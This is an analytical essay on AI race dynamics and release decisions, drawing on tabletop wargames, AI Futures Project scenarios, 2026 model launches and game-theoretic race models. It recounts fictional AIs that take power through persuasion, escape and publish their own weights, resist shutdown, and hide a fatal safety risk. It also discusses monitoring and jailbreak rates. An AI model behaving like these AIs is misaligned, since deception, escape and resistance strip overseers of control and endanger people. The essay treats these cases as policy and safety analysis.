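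The last row of the table assumes an open-weight release. Suppose the company instead sells access by renting 10 of its 50 units to small actors. The small actors would then direct 20 units, a fifth of the world's compute, with half of it running the better model. They would struggle to rent much more, because the top five also hold about 90 per cent of the money. The company can also cut them off at any time. In Kwa's game, the outcome of a power struggle inside an American AI company depended partly on who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. Customers who rent a model don't control the computers or the company's part of those instructions.

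### One AI or a million

The figures came in reply to a reader who had not played and thought the exercise might contain too few AIs. This reader expected future models, like today's, to get many of their goals from the system prompt and from scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and tasks. The developer's written specification of how the model should behave would mostly set limits on those goals. Two copies of a model with different instructions would then be equally intelligent AIs with different goals. The reader expected thousands or millions of such AIs, and considered one to four with different system prompts a large reduction.

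The organiser replied that the game did contain thousands or millions of factions with similar capabilities, but that nearly all of them were tiny. The copies in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same system prompt, or a few variants designed to work together towards OpenAI's goals. The organiser argued that a reasonable first approximation is to model one to four factions plus many minor AIs, which can cause trouble and give warnings but have no significant power.

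By the organiser's own figures, four factions are a good approximation in the middle of the game, when OpenAI's share peaks, but too few at the start. Economists and political scientists often convert unequal shares into an "effective number" of competitors by squaring each share, adding the squares and dividing one by the total. Five equal competitors count as five, while a market in which one firm has nearly everything counts as little more than one. At the start, OpenAI has 20 per cent, four rivals have 17.5 per cent each and tiny actors share the rest, so the effective number is about six. At OpenAI's peak, it has 50 per cent and four rivals have 10 per cent each, so the effective number is between three and four.

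Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, also arrives at a small number of decision-makers. He told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that one to five companies might each have one to three of their smartest AIs, running in a million copies, and that about ten minds would decide almost everything. Multiplying his ranges gives one to fifteen minds. Kokotajlo counts all the copies of a model as one mind with one set of values, while the organiser groups copies by their shared instructions.

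The two methods give similar counts while the model stays inside the company, because the copies share the same weights and have similar instructions. After a release, they can give opposite results. If an AI's goals come mostly from its prompt, public access creates many small, independent factions, but if they come mostly from the weights, each new user runs another copy with the same goals, and release adds the public's tenth to a faction that may already have half. The AI in Kwa's game was power-seeking, and if that tendency had persisted regardless of users' instructions, their copies would have been a poor check on the company's.

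Kwa's game partly supports the critical reader. One of the AIs' goals was to follow OpenAI's published specification, so they put principles such as human rights first and the system prompt second. AIs with different system prompts often came into conflict. However, the AI player made these choices, and a real model might behave differently. The power struggle also raises a problem for the organiser's position, because a facilitator who had fixed the number of factions beforehand would miss a split within one of them. If two executives each took over half of a company's data centres and wrote their own prompts, a faction with 50 per cent of the world's compute would become two with 25 per cent each.

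The number of factions also depends on how close the race is. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a written scenario, the leading company is only one month ahead of two strong American competitors. When a turn covers one to three months, such a lead can disappear within a single turn. A facilitator using that scenario would have to include several frontier AIs even if no company released one.

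Organisers can also assign a player to the small AIs. Parzival's *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)* announced a Munich version that lists a "decentralized AI agent ecosystem" as a role, alongside Xi Jinping, Elon Musk and *The New York Times*. The person in that role can spend the whole game looking for things that small AIs can do. But one person can coordinate them in ways that millions of separate users could not, so this version might exaggerate their influence. In the online game proposed in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, language models could play the other characters. Designers could then include hundreds of small factions, each with its own goal, and see whether they ever act together.

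### What small actors could still change

Compute share is a reasonable guide to who can do the most research or run the largest AI workforce, but a poorer guide to who can issue a useful warning. With public access, outside researchers could have examined the power-seeking AI that the companies' own tests missed, and only one of them would have needed to find the problem. If 1,000 researchers worked independently and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of finding it, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one would succeed.

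Real researchers would share many of the same methods, so their chances of finding the problem would not be independent. Kwa says that, as far as he knows, good tests for power-seeking and persuasion don't really exist, because suitable environments are hard to build. A thousand people using the same inadequate test could all miss the problem. A correct warning also has to reach someone who can act on it, and the five largest factions had about 90 per cent of the access to powerful people.

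Persuasion could also give small actors more influence than their hardware alone would. Kwa concluded that an AI can effectively take over the world by persuasion early in the game, when it is very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. Once AIs passed a certain level of capability, every important person needed AI advisers, and the AIs exploited conflicts between humans to advance their own goals. They could also influence the people who wrote the model's specification until it reflected the AI's values.

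If only one company has a frontier model, a president and his opponents may all take advice from that company's AI. Public access would let a minister ask a copy with different instructions the same question. Advising a few hundred decision-makers would take very little of the world's compute. The second opinion would be less useful if training had given both copies the same bias. Kwa is also unsure whether real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the exercises.

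Misuse depends even less on a large share of compute. Suppose designing a dangerous virus requires a frontier model and one hundred-thousandth of the world's compute. The small actors' tenth is then enough for 10,000 such projects, all of which are impossible while the model stays private and secure but feasible once its weights are public. A facilitator who ranks actors by compute would treat the public as a minor faction in both cases, even though a single accident like the one in RAND's Viral Uplift scenario could disrupt the plans of a company with half the world's compute.

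## Why simulated developers withhold or release a model

The writer of a scenario can spend months on a release decision and has to explain the company's reasons, whereas someone playing an AI company in a tabletop exercise may have half an hour to weigh lost sales against misuse. Two scenarios from the AI Futures Project explain those reasons in detail, and they differ mainly in how close the company's rivals are. Model releases in 2026 now allow a partial check on both scenarios.

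### What a developer gains and gives up

Releasing a model earns revenue, which also attracts investors to pay for the next data centre. A company with many users has more influence over governments, because those users build their work and software around its model, and shutting it down would disrupt other businesses.

Withholding a model frees the chips that would have run it for customers and hides the company's progress. Rivals can't study the model, train their own systems on its answers or use it in their research, and criminals can't use it unless they steal it.

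A developer's staff get the same research help from a model whether or not customers also have access. Withholding the model frees the chips that would have served customers and keeps rivals from using it. The value of keeping it from rivals depends heavily on how soon they will have a similar model.

Suppose a model triples the pace of research for anyone who has it, and rivals would need six months to build their own equivalent. If the developer withholds the model, it makes 18 months of ordinary progress while its rivals make six. If it sells access and rivals can use the model for research just as freely, everyone makes 18. Withholding therefore puts the developer 12 months further ahead. If rivals need only one month to build an equivalent, that gain shrinks to two months. The developer gives up sales in both cases, and if rivals are about to release a similar product, it may lose those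 customers permanently. The example overstates the gain from withholding, because a developer that sells access can limit what rivals do with the model, but the gain still shrinks as the developer's lead does.

### OpenBrain's models in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. They wrote the story one period at a time and rewrote it from scratch once, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They consider their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because the effects of AI on AI research begin to compound in 2027. By that standard, OpenBrain's long period of secrecy, which falls in the later part, is less well grounded than its early releases.

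| Period | OpenBrain's best model | Best OpenBrain models on sale | Who knows about the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 | Agent-0 | OpenBrain and the US government |
| 2026 | Agent-1, with regular updates | Agent-1, later also Agent-1-mini | Everyone |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini | Some OpenBrain staff, a few dozen American officials, Chinese spies |
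| March–June 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini | OpenBrain, the president and his advisers, China through its last spy |
| July–August 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | American officials, China and, from August, close allies |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | OpenBrain; China knows of the plans |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | Everyone, through a leak |

OpenBrain builds Agent-1 mainly to speed up AI research, and the model helps it improve its methods 50 per cent faster. The company starts selling Agent-1 in early 2026, once several public models, including one with open weights, have matched Agent-0. Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much, follows late in the year, when competitors again seem to be catching up.

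Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's research. The safety team finds that if the model escaped and wanted to survive, it might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites these dangers as its reason for not releasing the model. Kokotajlo and colleagues put "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing the decision, and add that the company really wants to concentrate on its own research. OpenBrain does show Agent-2 to the government, because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop the company and might find out anyway. The Department of Defense is most interested in the model's hacking ability, which it regards as a critical military advantage, so officials have their own reason to keep the model off the market.

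Agent-3 can do any programming task better than the best human programmers. OpenBrain expects to keep it in-house, so the safety team puts less effort into preventing customer misuse and more into finding out whether the model has developed goals of its own. A decision to withhold can therefore reinforce itself, because a model without strong defences against misuse takes more work to release later. Withholding the model also delays job losses, which gives the government more time to deal with them.

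Britain learns nothing about Agent-3 until August, when the White House gives its closest allies some information and limited access. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the British government's AI safety institute before deployment, but had defined deployment as external deployment only. Under that narrow legal definition, the company can keep its promise without telling Britain about the most capable AI in the world.

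In July, other American companies release AIs nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini. This model is weaker than Agent-3 and costs a tenth as much, but it is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Outside evaluators receive it a week before the launch. One of them trains it further on public data about biological weapons and gets detailed instructions that an amateur could follow. OpenBrain releases the model anyway, but keeps the weights on its own servers. The model is also very hard to "jailbreak", or trick into breaking its rules.

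OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in January because of the danger it poses, but releases Agent-3-mini in July even though evaluators consider it extremely dangerous. By then, OpenBrain's competitors have improved their products. Each of the company's three releases in 2026 and 2027 comes when competitors are catching up, and each time it releases enough to get ahead again. A facilitator could use this pattern as a rule in an exercise. The public could then infer from the models on sale roughly what the second-best company can do, but little about what the leader can do.

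OpenBrain never considers selling Agent-4. About 300,000 copies of the model make a year's progress in AI methods every week, and evidence mounts that it is working against the company. The safety team wants to stop using it, but the leadership hesitates because the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. Then a whistleblower gives an internal memo to the *New York Times*. Voters, Congress and foreign governments learn that Agent-4 exists and may be out of control, and the allies discover that they have been seeing obsolete models. OpenBrain had avoided months of gradual scrutiny by keeping the model secret, and it now faces subpoenas, protests and a government committee that shares control of its management.

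The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the committee slows development and one in which it keeps racing. The committee is deciding whether OpenBrain's own staff should keep using Agent-4, so a simulation that models only public release would leave out the most important access decision in the scenario.

### Customers and research compete for chips

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, estimates how the leading company divides its computing power.

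| Use of the company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Internal research and data generation | 25% | 30% | 47% | 63% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The company's total computing power grows from the equivalent of 250,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 to 15 million in late 2027. Customers get a smaller share of it but still about 24 times as much computing power as before, while internal research and data generation get about 150 times as much. Annual revenue rises from $45 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2027, even though the company withholds its best model for most of 2027. A cheaper, weaker model can earn this revenue as long as no competitor sells a better one.

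In late 2027, running the AI researchers takes only 6 per cent of the company's compute, while their experiments take 35 per cent. Dean keeps the researchers' share low to leave enough hardware for the experiments. Serving customers therefore takes compute mainly from experiments. If the company closed its public service and gave all the freed compute to experiments, their share would rise to 48 per cent, an increase of more than a third. This gain is small compared with the tenfold and fiftyfold speed-ups that AI 2027 attributes to Agent-3 and Agent-4, which the company would have with or without customers.

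Dean calls this part of the supplement a best guess rather than an informed forecast. He expects the customers' share to fall partly because companies will delay releasing models that are more useful in the companies' own research. The percentages follow from the assumption that companies withhold their best models, so they are not evidence that companies will.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. That is somewhat more than the $40 billion Dean projected for the leading company. Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs. Dean estimated that training runs used 40 per cent of all compute that year and experiments only 4 per cent. The categories don't match exactly, since Dean counts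 data generation separately. Still, Epoch AI's estimate suggests that experiments were already using a lot of hardware before AI did much of the research. Companies in that position released models anyway, so a shortage of chips for research may be a weaker reason to withhold than AI 2027 implies.

### Two rivals one month behind

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the AI Futures Project moves OpenBrain's competitors much closer. NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs are only a month behind, and all three companies are selling strong models in early 2027.

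By May the simulated developers have better models, and their executives argue about whether to release them. Some want to give the engineers more time to fix faults, and think it wasteful to serve the company's most expensive model to customers when research could use the compute. Others reply that the first company to market gets the revenue and investment it needs to keep expanding its data centres and energy supply. Both sides are arguing about compute for research, because selling a model uses up chips now but pays for more later.

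The executives who favour release win, and the companies sell agents that can do much of software engineering and other remote work. In AI 2027, by contrast, OpenBrain is selling nothing better than Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini in May 2027, because no competitor has yet forced it to release a stronger model.

A hospital network then uses NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the system faster, the model removes a rarely used safety check, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. NeuroMorph's researchers discover that Neuro-2 had identified the risk but didn't report it. The company takes the model off the market, which it can do only because it never published the weights, and raises the share of compute it spends on safety from 4 to 9 per cent. Congress requires AI companies to hand over the weights of their frontier models for national security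 tests.

Close competition produces one early wave of releases, and then developers go back to keeping their best models in-house. NeuroMorph and Elaris both use their next models internally, and by November the strongest version of Elaris's model is far more capable than anything the public can use.

In the commentary on the scenario, its main writer argues that a close race creates a "race to market" alongside the race in research, because companies need capital. He thinks releasing powerful models probably reduces the danger of losing control of AI and the danger that a few people gain too much power through it, because people see what the models can do and demand more scrutiny. In the story, unemployment and the hospital deaths prepare the public to react strongly when the memo about Agent-4 leaks. A close race also tempts each company to devote less to safety, but he gives this effect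 little weight because in AI 2027 OpenBrain already uses only 3 per cent of its compute for safety.

The argument for early release depends on the first accident being frightening but small. If the writer had instead made a released model help start a pandemic, early release would look like a disaster. The scenario also differs from AI 2027 in that Agent-4 fights back when the government tries to shut it down, making AI safe is slightly easier, and the US government is somewhat more competent. The board meetings take place before Agent-4 exists, so its resistance can't explain their outcome. But the easier safety problem could have contributed as much as the releases to the relatively good ending.

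Later, the United States uses restricted release to gain other governments' cooperation, a motive that neither side raises in the boardroom. Agent-4 escapes, publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments. The United States makes a competing offer of 15 per cent of its AI computing power and access to the best version of Elaris's model. Governments that accept must let American inspectors search their large data centres for Agent-4. A player in a tabletop exercise could also use a model that nobody else has to gain cooperation.

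### The releases of 2026

OpenAI and Google both sold their strongest announced models to the public in the autumn of 2026, after short periods of restricted release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk framework. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards, and Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

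OpenAI withheld the rest of the model only briefly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that a limited set of organisations would start using the model that day and that all paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that the model was reaching Business and Pro customers a day later.

According to Reuters, OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra in-house, shelving a public release planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenBrain likewise doesn't sell Agent-4, a model it can't trust, but it had never set a release date. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* recounts that OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, so safety concerns were affecting its research as well as its sales.

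On November 17 OpenAI released a successor. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the model for everyday work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Astra's price by 20 per cent and claimed a higher score than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5 per cent of the cost.

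Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon when it introduced the model on September 30. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* describes a programme called Fairwind, in which Google vets organisations, admits only approved teams and forbids them to share or resell their access. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that Google planned to give paying subscribers access once it was convinced that the model was robust enough. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced on October 13 that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers would get access, although Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that users of the free version still had to wait. Anthropic also limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

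### Where the scenarios fit

Competition seems to have influenced these releases much as it does in both scenarios. OpenAI cut its price and compared itself with Anthropic. Google sold Argon at half its normal price until the end of November, and Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that the model matched GPT-6 Astra's score on a widely used index at 60 per cent of the cost per task. Because the competitors are so close, the three-company scenario describes the market of late 2026 better than AI 2027 does. Google also let governments and trusted partners see Argon first, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

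The 2026 releases can't yet refute AI 2027's account of secrecy, because in the scenario OpenBrain is still selling its best model in late 2026 and begins to withhold only in January 2027. When models are compared by capability instead of date, the real companies look more willing to sell than OpenBrain. OpenBrain withholds Agent-2, which is slightly worse than the best human hackers and speeds up AI research. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is at the Critical level for cybersecurity and is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the "High" level for contributing to AI research. OpenAI sells it to anyone with a subscription.

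This comparison is also limited because OpenAI's levels don't correspond to the abilities of fictional models, and Agent-2 may be the better researcher. In an outside evaluation reported by Infobae, Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model could break into a fully protected target. A public release also doesn't prove that the company has nothing stronger in-house. OpenBrain, for example, sells Agent-3-mini while using Agent-3, and customers can't tell how large the difference is.

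OpenAI also treated internal use as a separate decision. Infobae reports that before OpenAI let more staff use GPT-6.2 Astra in its programming tool, it tested the model's behaviour, better isolated its research systems and built a central monitor that can stop the model's tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses each new model in its research as soon as it can, and nobody outside the company has a say in that until the leak.

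Monitoring also uses compute, which the boardroom debate leaves out. OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' copies of GPT-6 Astra use tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Dean does allow for monitoring, setting aside 3 or 4 per cent of compute in 2027 as a rough rule of thumb. If monitoring needs more than that, serving each customer takes more hardware away from research than his table implies.

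### One model with different safeguards

OpenBrain's usual compromise is to sell a smaller version of a model and keep the full one to itself. The smaller model gives the public less capability and costs less to run, but tests of GPT-6.2 cast doubt on how much safer this is. Infobae reports an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and the engine that runs its code. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts. The lighter GPT-6.2 Sol did so in 50.5 per cent, compared with 31.5 per cent for the older and larger GPT-6 Astra. A facilitator who assumes that a "mini" model is much less dangerous could be badly wrong.

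OpenAI relied on restricting what customers could do with GPT-6 Astra. The public version had limits on cybersecurity, while selected testers could use the model's full abilities. Neither scenario includes different restrictions for different customers. OpenBrain trains its models to refuse harmful requests, but applies the same rules to all its customers. The four levels of access used so far don't account for this kind of release either, because GPT-6 Astra was publicly available for most work but restricted for advanced hacking.

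An exercise could represent this by recording access separately for each dangerous ability. In January 2027, for example, OpenBrain's player could sell Agent-2 for office work, block hacking for ordinary customers and give the full version to people who defend hospitals and power grids. The company would earn money, defenders would have time to fix flaws, and the public would find out how good the model was. But blocking can also affect legitimate users. According to Infobae, OpenAI admits that its limits on GPT-6.2 hinder some legitimate security research and make the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work.

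The facilitator would also need to decide how often the safeguards fail. If they stop 99 per cent of harmful requests and attackers make 1,000 attempts, about ten will get through. The failure rate can rise from one model to the next. In early tests, GPT-6.2 was worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around its rules, and OpenAI adjusted its limits in response.

Separate safeguards would make it harder for OpenBrain to cite misuse as a reason to withhold Agent-2, since it could block the most dangerous functions and sell the rest. They would do little to protect its lead over competitors, who would want Agent-2 for ordinary programming and designing experiments. OpenBrain could hardly block those uses without ruining the product for everyone else. If a player still refuses to sell the model after the facilitator offers reliable safeguards, the more likely motive is to keep a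 research lead.

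## Mathematical models of racing and release

A mathematical model makes a motive like this explicit because the modeller has to write down what each player gains from every outcome. In the best-known models of AI races, a company or country decides only how fast or how carefully to work, not whether to offer others access to its AI systems. People still often cite these models in arguments about openness and secrecy. A few recent models do include a choice about access, which raises different questions.

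Most of these models are solved by finding a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. In some equilibria, all the players would do better if they changed their choices together.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so a weak team can win by cutting precautions. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

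A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its "enmity". At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A higher µ makes skill matter more compared with risk-taking. When µ is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions beats any team that keeps all of them, but when µ is 10, dropping precautions seldom changes the winner.

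Armstrong and colleagues solve the game under three assumptions about what the teams know. Suppose Alder and Birch, the developers from the earlier example, are racing with µ at 2 and enmity at 1, and their randomly assigned capabilities are 1.5 for Alder and 1.2 for Birch.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose complete safety. Alder could lower its safety level to 0.9 and win about 55 per cent of the time instead of 50, but one in ten of those wins would be a disaster, so its chance of winning without a disaster would fall to about 49 per cent. Since both teams choose complete safety, Alder wins this race because it is more capable, and there is no disaster.

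If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium safety level is half that capability. Alder therefore chooses a safety level of 0.75 and Birch chooses 0.6. Alder still wins, but now with a 25 per cent chance of disaster. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety more because it would probably lose anyway, so the extra risk seldom spoils a victory and the higher score might help it win.

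If both teams know both capabilities, Alder sees that it leads by only 0.3. It sets its safety level at 0.3, since at any higher level Birch could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The chance of disaster is now 70 per cent. If the gap were large, with capabilities of 1.9 and 0.5 for instance, Alder would know that it could take every precaution and still win. But close races are common enough that this kind of knowledge is harmful on average.

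The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four settings and gives the chance of disaster averaged over all possible capabilities.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

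In every row, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, but in the third row they are safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when skill matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

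### Knowing a rival's strength and having its model

In this model, information means knowledge of how capable a team is. Publishing a test score gives rivals only that knowledge, while publishing an AI system's weights also gives them a system they can use and build on. The model cannot represent this second effect because it assigns every team's capability at random before the race begins.

Drawing a conclusion about release requires adding a rule for how much release helps rivals. Suppose Alder publishes its weights and Birch's capability rises from 1.2 to 1.5. Alder's lead disappears, its equilibrium safety level falls to zero, and disaster is certain. This result, which would be a striking argument against open weights, comes entirely from the added rule. Alder would also have no reason to publish, because customers, revenue and reputation have no value in this game.

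Secrecy about a withheld system fits the mathematical model better, because it reduces what rivals know. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance was close to the real situation, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test one another's products within days of release, but they must still guess what competitors use internally. This puts them somewhere between knowing only their own capability and knowing everyone's.

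The model works for any number of teams, but a team cannot become more capable during the race by using the AI it has already built. Armstrong and colleagues mention possible refinements, including uncertain information, different levels of enmity and a race that unfolds over time, but none involves a choice about access.

### Two countries decide whether to accelerate

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, criticise Armstrong and colleagues for leaving out the incentives behind players' decisions to invest. In their own model for RAND, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. It receives a payoff A, and the other receives B, the gain from adopting AGI developed elsewhere. If both choose the same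 pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x, below one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

The report leaves these quantities as letters. As an example, suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 per cent. The table shows what one country can expect.

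| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country stays at baseline | 6 | 4 − c |
| Country accelerates | 8 − c | 6 − c |

If c is 1, a country that accelerates gets 7 instead of 6 against a cautious rival and 5 instead of 3 against a fast one. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although both would have received 6 by staying at baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival gets 5, which is less than it would get by staying at baseline, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country facing a fast rival gets 3 by accelerating and only 1 by holding back. The countries then have a coordination problem, in which each will be cautious if it trusts the other to be.

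The result changes where (0.5 − x)(A − B) = c, which is at c = 2 in this example. The left-hand side is a country's expected gain from accelerating alone, before subtracting c for the danger.

The model makes restraint harder by assuming that both countries incur the full cost once either accelerates, even if the cautious country develops AGI first. Caution therefore does nothing to reduce the danger once a rival has accelerated. If the cost instead arose only when the country that reached AGI first had accelerated, then with the same numbers, a country would stay at baseline even against a fast rival if c were above 8, because it would avoid the cost in each race it won. This variant is not in the RAND report, but Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost among the assumptions that future work could change.

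The countries also choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In each round, AGI fails to appear with probability p, and the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose these returns are 2 each when both are cautious and 1 each when both accelerate, and that a country accelerating alone gets 3. Let c be 1, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If each country must commit to one pace for the whole game, mutual restraint fails for any p, because accelerating has a higher payoff both before AGI and when it arrives.

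Restraint becomes possible if countries can respond to each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, each stays at baseline until the other accelerates, then accelerates permanently. With these numbers, the threat deters cheating as long as AGI has less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving in any given round. If the chance is higher, the cheater will probably win before the punishment does it much harm. The strategy also depends on each country being able to tell whether the other has accelerated, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification.

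This model doesn't include a decision about release, but B depends on how much the loser benefits from the winner's AGI. Suppose everyone knew beforehand that the winner would share it widely, and that this raised B from 2 to 8. The gain from accelerating alone would fall from 2 to 0.5. With c still at 1, the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination problem in which mutual restraint was stable. A promise to share AGI after the race could therefore reduce the pressure to accelerate, because losing would be less painful. In the extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, publishing weights during the race helped a competitor catch up and made disaster certain. Both conclusions need assumptions that the original models don't contain. The winner would also need a reason to keep its promise, and sharing AGI could raise c by making misuse easier.

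Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they combine the benefits of developing AGI with those of spreading and adopting it. They also assume that governments direct their companies, so the model excludes companies that release products against their government's wishes. The model includes only two countries, which leaves out third parties, and it fixes the chance of AGI in each round, which leaves out the feedback from a developer using its own AI in research. They suggest that future work could include more players and a probability of AGI that changes as knowledge accumulates.

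### Sabotage and preventive attacks

A country that is falling behind can also try to slow its rival down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) makes sabotage central to a sequence of games between the United States and China. In the first game, which the countries play once, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The equilibrium is therefore mutual sabotage, which makes the game another prisoner's dilemma.

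Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike and destabilising "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough. Each addition makes the competition more intense and less stable. Repeated play can support restraint through the grim trigger strategy, but it does not guarantee it. Abraham and colleagues point out that two countries in a prisoner's dilemma that know which round is last have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Even without a known last round, the threat of punishment works only if they care enough about later rounds.

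Cooperation becomes possible in Root's final extension, where existential and systemic risks build up over time through misuse, misalignment or proliferation. Like the cost c in the other RAND model, these risks give both countries something to lose from the race itself. Root envisions the two states cooperating on non-proliferation, which would limit the spread of dangerous capabilities to others. This is closer to the question of access than a choice of speed is. An open-weight release by an American or Chinese company could add to the danger that both governments face. But the players are the two governments, so the games can't explain why a company would publish or withhold a model, or how a third country would use what it obtained.

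RAND is also studying sabotage with human players. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI progress. Its designers want to find out how players' beliefs about the path and timing of AI development affect their behaviour and tolerance for risk, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. RAND describes the results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they are a weak test of Root's equilibrium.

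Such a game could still reveal behaviour that the equations leave out. Root's players prefer sabotage because of the payoffs Root assigns them. A person playing China's leader might refuse to attack an American data centre despite the same incentives, or might attack because of a mistaken belief about what is inside. If the facilitator let an American company withhold its best model in some games and release it in others, the results might indicate whether secrecy makes that mistake more likely.

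### Choosing how much to open

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) adds the release decision to a model of a winner-takes-all research and development race. In one version, players must choose between open-sourcing their work and keeping it closed. In another, they can open part of it, for example by publishing the weights. This continuous choice captures some of the intermediate levels of access that models of speed and caution cannot represent.

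A richer choice makes the game harder to solve. For the open-or-closed version, Mladenovic and colleagues prove that determining whether a certain kind of stable outcome exists is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Two developers with two options each have only four combinations to check, but 20 developers have more than a million. Modellers therefore have a practical reason to keep the number of players small, even though real markets have many companies whose release decisions affect one another.

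### A head start for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on cyberattacks and the order in which people get access to a new model. Its game has a developer, a defender who repairs software and an adversary who attacks it. The developer moves first. It can release its new model to everyone, give it to the defender for a fixed period before public release, or withhold it from both for the whole game. The defender and adversary learn the developer's decision and then play up to 48 rounds, each representing a week.

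A defender and an adversary compete over one to three flaws in the same software. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The adversary has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Once a patch is out, the adversary can instead study it to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. In every round, both choose an action at the same time, and each side's probability of success depends on the AI model it has. Each can see exactly how far the other has got.

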